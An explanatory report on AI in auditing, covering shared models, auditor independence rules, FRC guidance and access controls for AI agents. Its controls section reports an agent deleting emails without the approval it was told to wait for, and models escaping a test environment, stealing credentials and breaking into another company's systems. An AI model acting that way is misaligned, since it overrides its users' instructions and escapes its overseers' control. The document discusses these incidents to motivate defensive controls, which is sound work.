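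Suppose a manufacturer's customers owe it $100 million at the end of the year. The company asks an AI model how much of that they will fail to pay, and the model estimates $2 million. The auditor runs the same model in a separate session, gets $2.1 million, and accepts the company's figure because the two are close. But if the model has learned to underestimate the risk in that industry, both estimates are too low for the same reason. If customers fail to pay $5 million, the company has overstated its profit by $3 million.

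Under the standards of the PCAOB, the American audit oversight board, an auditor can test an estimate in three ways: examining how the company made it, making an independent estimate, or looking at what happened after the year ended. Sharing a model with the company undermines the auditor's independent estimate. It does far less harm to the check on later events, because whether customers pay in January and February doesn't depend on the model. But some debts won't fall due until after the auditor has to sign.

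If audit firms share an AI model, companies could also have less reason to change auditors. A company that switches firms after ten years pays for a fresh look at its books, and it gets less of one if the old and new firms rely on the same model.

#### Alliances with AI suppliers

Large audit firms sometimes work with technology companies such as Nvidia to develop AI agents, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). Some also sell their partners' products. In May 2024 PwC announced that it would be the first firm to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. An auditor whose firm sells a model has some reason to play down errors the model made in a client's accounts, since publicity about them could hurt the firm's sales.

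Existing independence rules mainly cover the auditor's dealings with the company it audits, so they reach only some of these relationships.

| Relationship | Do independence rules reach it? |
|---|---|
| The audit firm designs the AI system that produces its client's accounts | Yes, American law bans this for public companies |
| The audit firm sells or licenses its own AI tool to a client | Yes, the international ethics code applies its limits on non-audit services |
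| The audit firm develops a product with an AI supplier that it audits | Yes, the SEC bans direct business relationships with audit clients |
| The audit firm pays a client for data to build a tool | Possibly, if the two share a commercial interest |
| The audit firm resells a model from a supplier it doesn't audit, and a client buys that model elsewhere | Usually not |
| The audit firm and its client rent the same model separately | Usually not |

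PwC audited Nvidia's accounts for the 2025 financial year, so it couldn't go into business with Nvidia, though it could buy Nvidia's chips as an ordinary customer. A firm that doesn't audit Nvidia can form an alliance with it and still audit companies that depend on Nvidia's technology.

The SEC also applies a general test, which is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. It considers, among other things, whether the auditor is checking its own work. A very close alliance might fail this test, but renting the same model as the client probably wouldn't, because the audit firm did none of the client's work. The rule would cover a shared model only if it counted the model or its supplier as the same person in both roles.

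The international code comes somewhat closer. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the code, published its *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* in 2023. Accounting Today's *IESBA revises accounting ethics code for tech advances* reports that the new independence rules apply to audits of periods that began on or after 15 December 2024. The rules cover firms that sell, resell or license technology to an audit client, according to ICAS's *IESBA revises Code of Ethics to respond to transformative effects of technology*. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* adds that the code now addresses commercial dependencies that can arise when a firm uses technology to serve its audit clients. The code also names automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when other information casts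 doubt on it. IESBA plans no further changes for now but has promised guidance on AI for the end of 2026.

### What auditors may pass on to clients

On 16 November 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, published guidance on sharing insights from AI with the companies they audit. This problem is closer to the old one of auditors selling consulting to their clients. Suppose an auditor's AI tool reads all of a retailer's stock records and finds that nobody is checking deliveries at one warehouse. Auditing standards require the auditor to report serious weaknesses of this kind, so reporting them isn't a non-audit service. But the same tool might work out which products the retailer should stop selling, which has little to do with the audit.

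Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists the four threats that the FRC sees in such advice:

- A management threat arises if the auditor in effect helps to run the company.
- A self-review threat arises if the auditor later has to check figures that its own advice shaped.
- A self-interest threat arises if the auditor hopes to gain from the insight. The risk may be higher when the tool is one the client lacks, because outsiders may think the auditor is showing it off as a "basis for winning future work".
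- A familiarity threat arises if regular advice on unrelated subjects makes the auditor look too close to the managers.

The FRC warned firms not to overhype their AI to sell more services, according to Hodge (2026) in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*. The warning helps keep auditors from having a stake in the verdict. It adds little work for firms, because the guidance sets no new requirements and auditors don't have to document a formal review of every insight. But firms have to judge for themselves how an informed outsider would see them, and the auditors and advisers in the earlier experiments judged their own bias poorly.

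The guidance also covers auditors who let a client's managers use the technology directly (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). This access might create a further problem, because managers could test a doubtful entry on the auditor's tool and rewrite the entry until the tool stopped flagging it, much as a clinic could test its letters on a copy of the insurer's model.

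Audit firms also want to train AI tools on the client records they see, which raises a separate concern about confidentiality. The international code requires a firm to get the client's authorisation first, and the FRC understands this requirement to cover data derived from the records. The FRC's *Technical Advisory Group Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that one firm asked what would happen if a client later withdrew its authorisation, since some tools can't unlearn data. The FRC left that question mainly to the firms' lawyers. Clients can therefore refuse before training begins, but they may not be able to have their information removed afterwards.

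### The auditor remains responsible

Regulators and professional bodies agree that people remain responsible when they use AI. The FRC, which regulates auditors, said in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that the human auditor is always accountable. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, took the same position in a practice aid described in Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026). The partner in charge of an audit has to understand the AI tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly.

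The AICPA also advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting. An auditor who does this could record which model the client used for each important estimate, then use another model or look for outside evidence. That might be difficult. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) acknowledges that a firm may be unable to get as much information about a tool it bought as it would have about one it built. The client may know even less about the model inside its accounting software.

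Firms such as EY are already using AI agents, but much of the detailed guidance is still to come. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published the first part of its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* in November 2026. It expects to publish the guide on using and overseeing AI tools during an audit in April or May 2027, and the one on monitoring them afterwards that summer. None of the guides will introduce new requirements.

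### Controls for AI agents

Companies that give AI agents access to money or records face the problem that Clark and Wilson described in 1987, and can reuse much of its solution. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes a separation-of-duties control, AC-5, which requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match. NIST's explanation refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", so an organisation could arguably comply by giving two sessions of one model different roles. That would limit what each session can do, but it wouldn't make their judgments independent of each other.

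#### A separate identity for each agent

Permissions work only if a system can identify each agent. Currently, an agent usually logs in with its user's credentials, so a shop or bank can't tell it apart from the user. If a buyer asks an agent to order ten laptops and it orders twelve, the shop has no reason to refuse, and the record will show that the buyer ordered twelve.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want each agent to carry credentials that establish who the user is, which company operates the agent and what the user has authorised. The credentials would expire quickly and cover a single task, and the user could cancel them immediately. A shop could then refuse the extra two laptops. NIST began work on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and in its first paper it asks whether existing identity standards could cover them. Warner's draft bill would have NIST develop such credentials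 but wouldn't require companies to adopt them.

Separate identities mainly help against fraud, because they show who did what and let a system apply different limits to each agent. They also help protect confidentiality, since a system can record which client's files each agent has opened. They would be expensive to introduce, because every bank, hospital and shop would need a way to check them. They also wouldn't improve a second check unless they named the underlying model, which isn't among the three facts on the Stanford list. Otherwise, an insurer could check the identity of a clinic's agent and still not know that it ran on the same model as the insurer's own agent.

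#### Permissions outside the model

In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta told her agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. Her instruction was only text the model was supposed to follow, and the agent was able to delete them. If the email system had let it read and label messages but not delete them, the same mistake would have done no damage.

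Organisations should therefore enforce limits in the email or payment system itself, where the model can't change them. A wrongdoer then still needs an accomplice, and the limits can also keep an agent out of a rival client's files. The main difficulty is setting permissions narrowly enough, since agents routinely receive far more access than a task requires. The Model Context Protocol, one of the most widely used standards for connecting agents to other systems, doesn't help, because it still makes authorisation optional.

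A capable agent may also bypass its permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Credentials that expire within minutes are less useful to a thief, but they wouldn't have closed the previously unknown security hole that the models also used.

There is little evidence on how much external limits reduce ordinary mistakes. In the radiology experiment, adding fixed rules to basic permissions made no clear difference to serious errors.

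#### No approval of one's own request

A ban on approving one's own request is easy to evade if the payment system compares only account names, because an agent that can create other agents could ask one of them for approval. The system should therefore record who the requesting agent works for and which agent created it, and reject any approver that works for the same party or was created by the same agent. This extends Sandhu's idea of storing the clerks' names with the voucher.

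With that record, an employee can't use one agent to request a payment and another to approve it, so fraud again requires an accomplice. The record adds little delay, because software can compare the entries instantly. But it doesn't make the approver better at spotting mistakes. FedEx plans to divide its AI workforce into worker, manager and audit agents, and Genasci Smith and colleagues cite this as recognition that agents need a structure of accountability. They give no results, so the example doesn't show whether the audit agents catch what the others miss. That will depend partly on whether the audit agents run on the same model as the others and whether they have evidence from other sources.

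#### A named person who answers for the decision

A human approver can restore both the second check and the need for an accomplice if she examines what she approves. She can phone the supplier or check the storeroom. The risk of losing her job over a bad decision gives her a reason to take care, though her employer may reward her for approving quickly.

The main drawback is the time she spends checking. If a company makes 1,000 payments a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checking takes more than 33 hours, which is a full day's work for more than four people. If only 30 of the payments exceed $10,000 and the company checks only those, it takes an hour. Genasci Smith and colleagues likewise want consent only for certain high-stakes actions by an agent. In the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), people review an agent's work at specific control points.

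A threshold can be evaded, as the finance director at Yale did by keeping her orders below $10,000. An agent could split a large payment into a hundred small ones in a second, either because someone told it to or because the small ones went through faster. The system should therefore also add up payments to the same recipient and send the total to a person once it passes the limit.

A signature doesn't show how carefully the signer checked. The nurses who signed for each other's doses had met the formal requirement for a second person. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists human review as one of four ways to gain confidence in an AI tool, alongside system design, certification and staff training, and leaves the balance to each firm's judgment. A company could measure what its approvers catch by mixing a few known false invoices in with the real ones, without saying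 when, and counting how many they approve.
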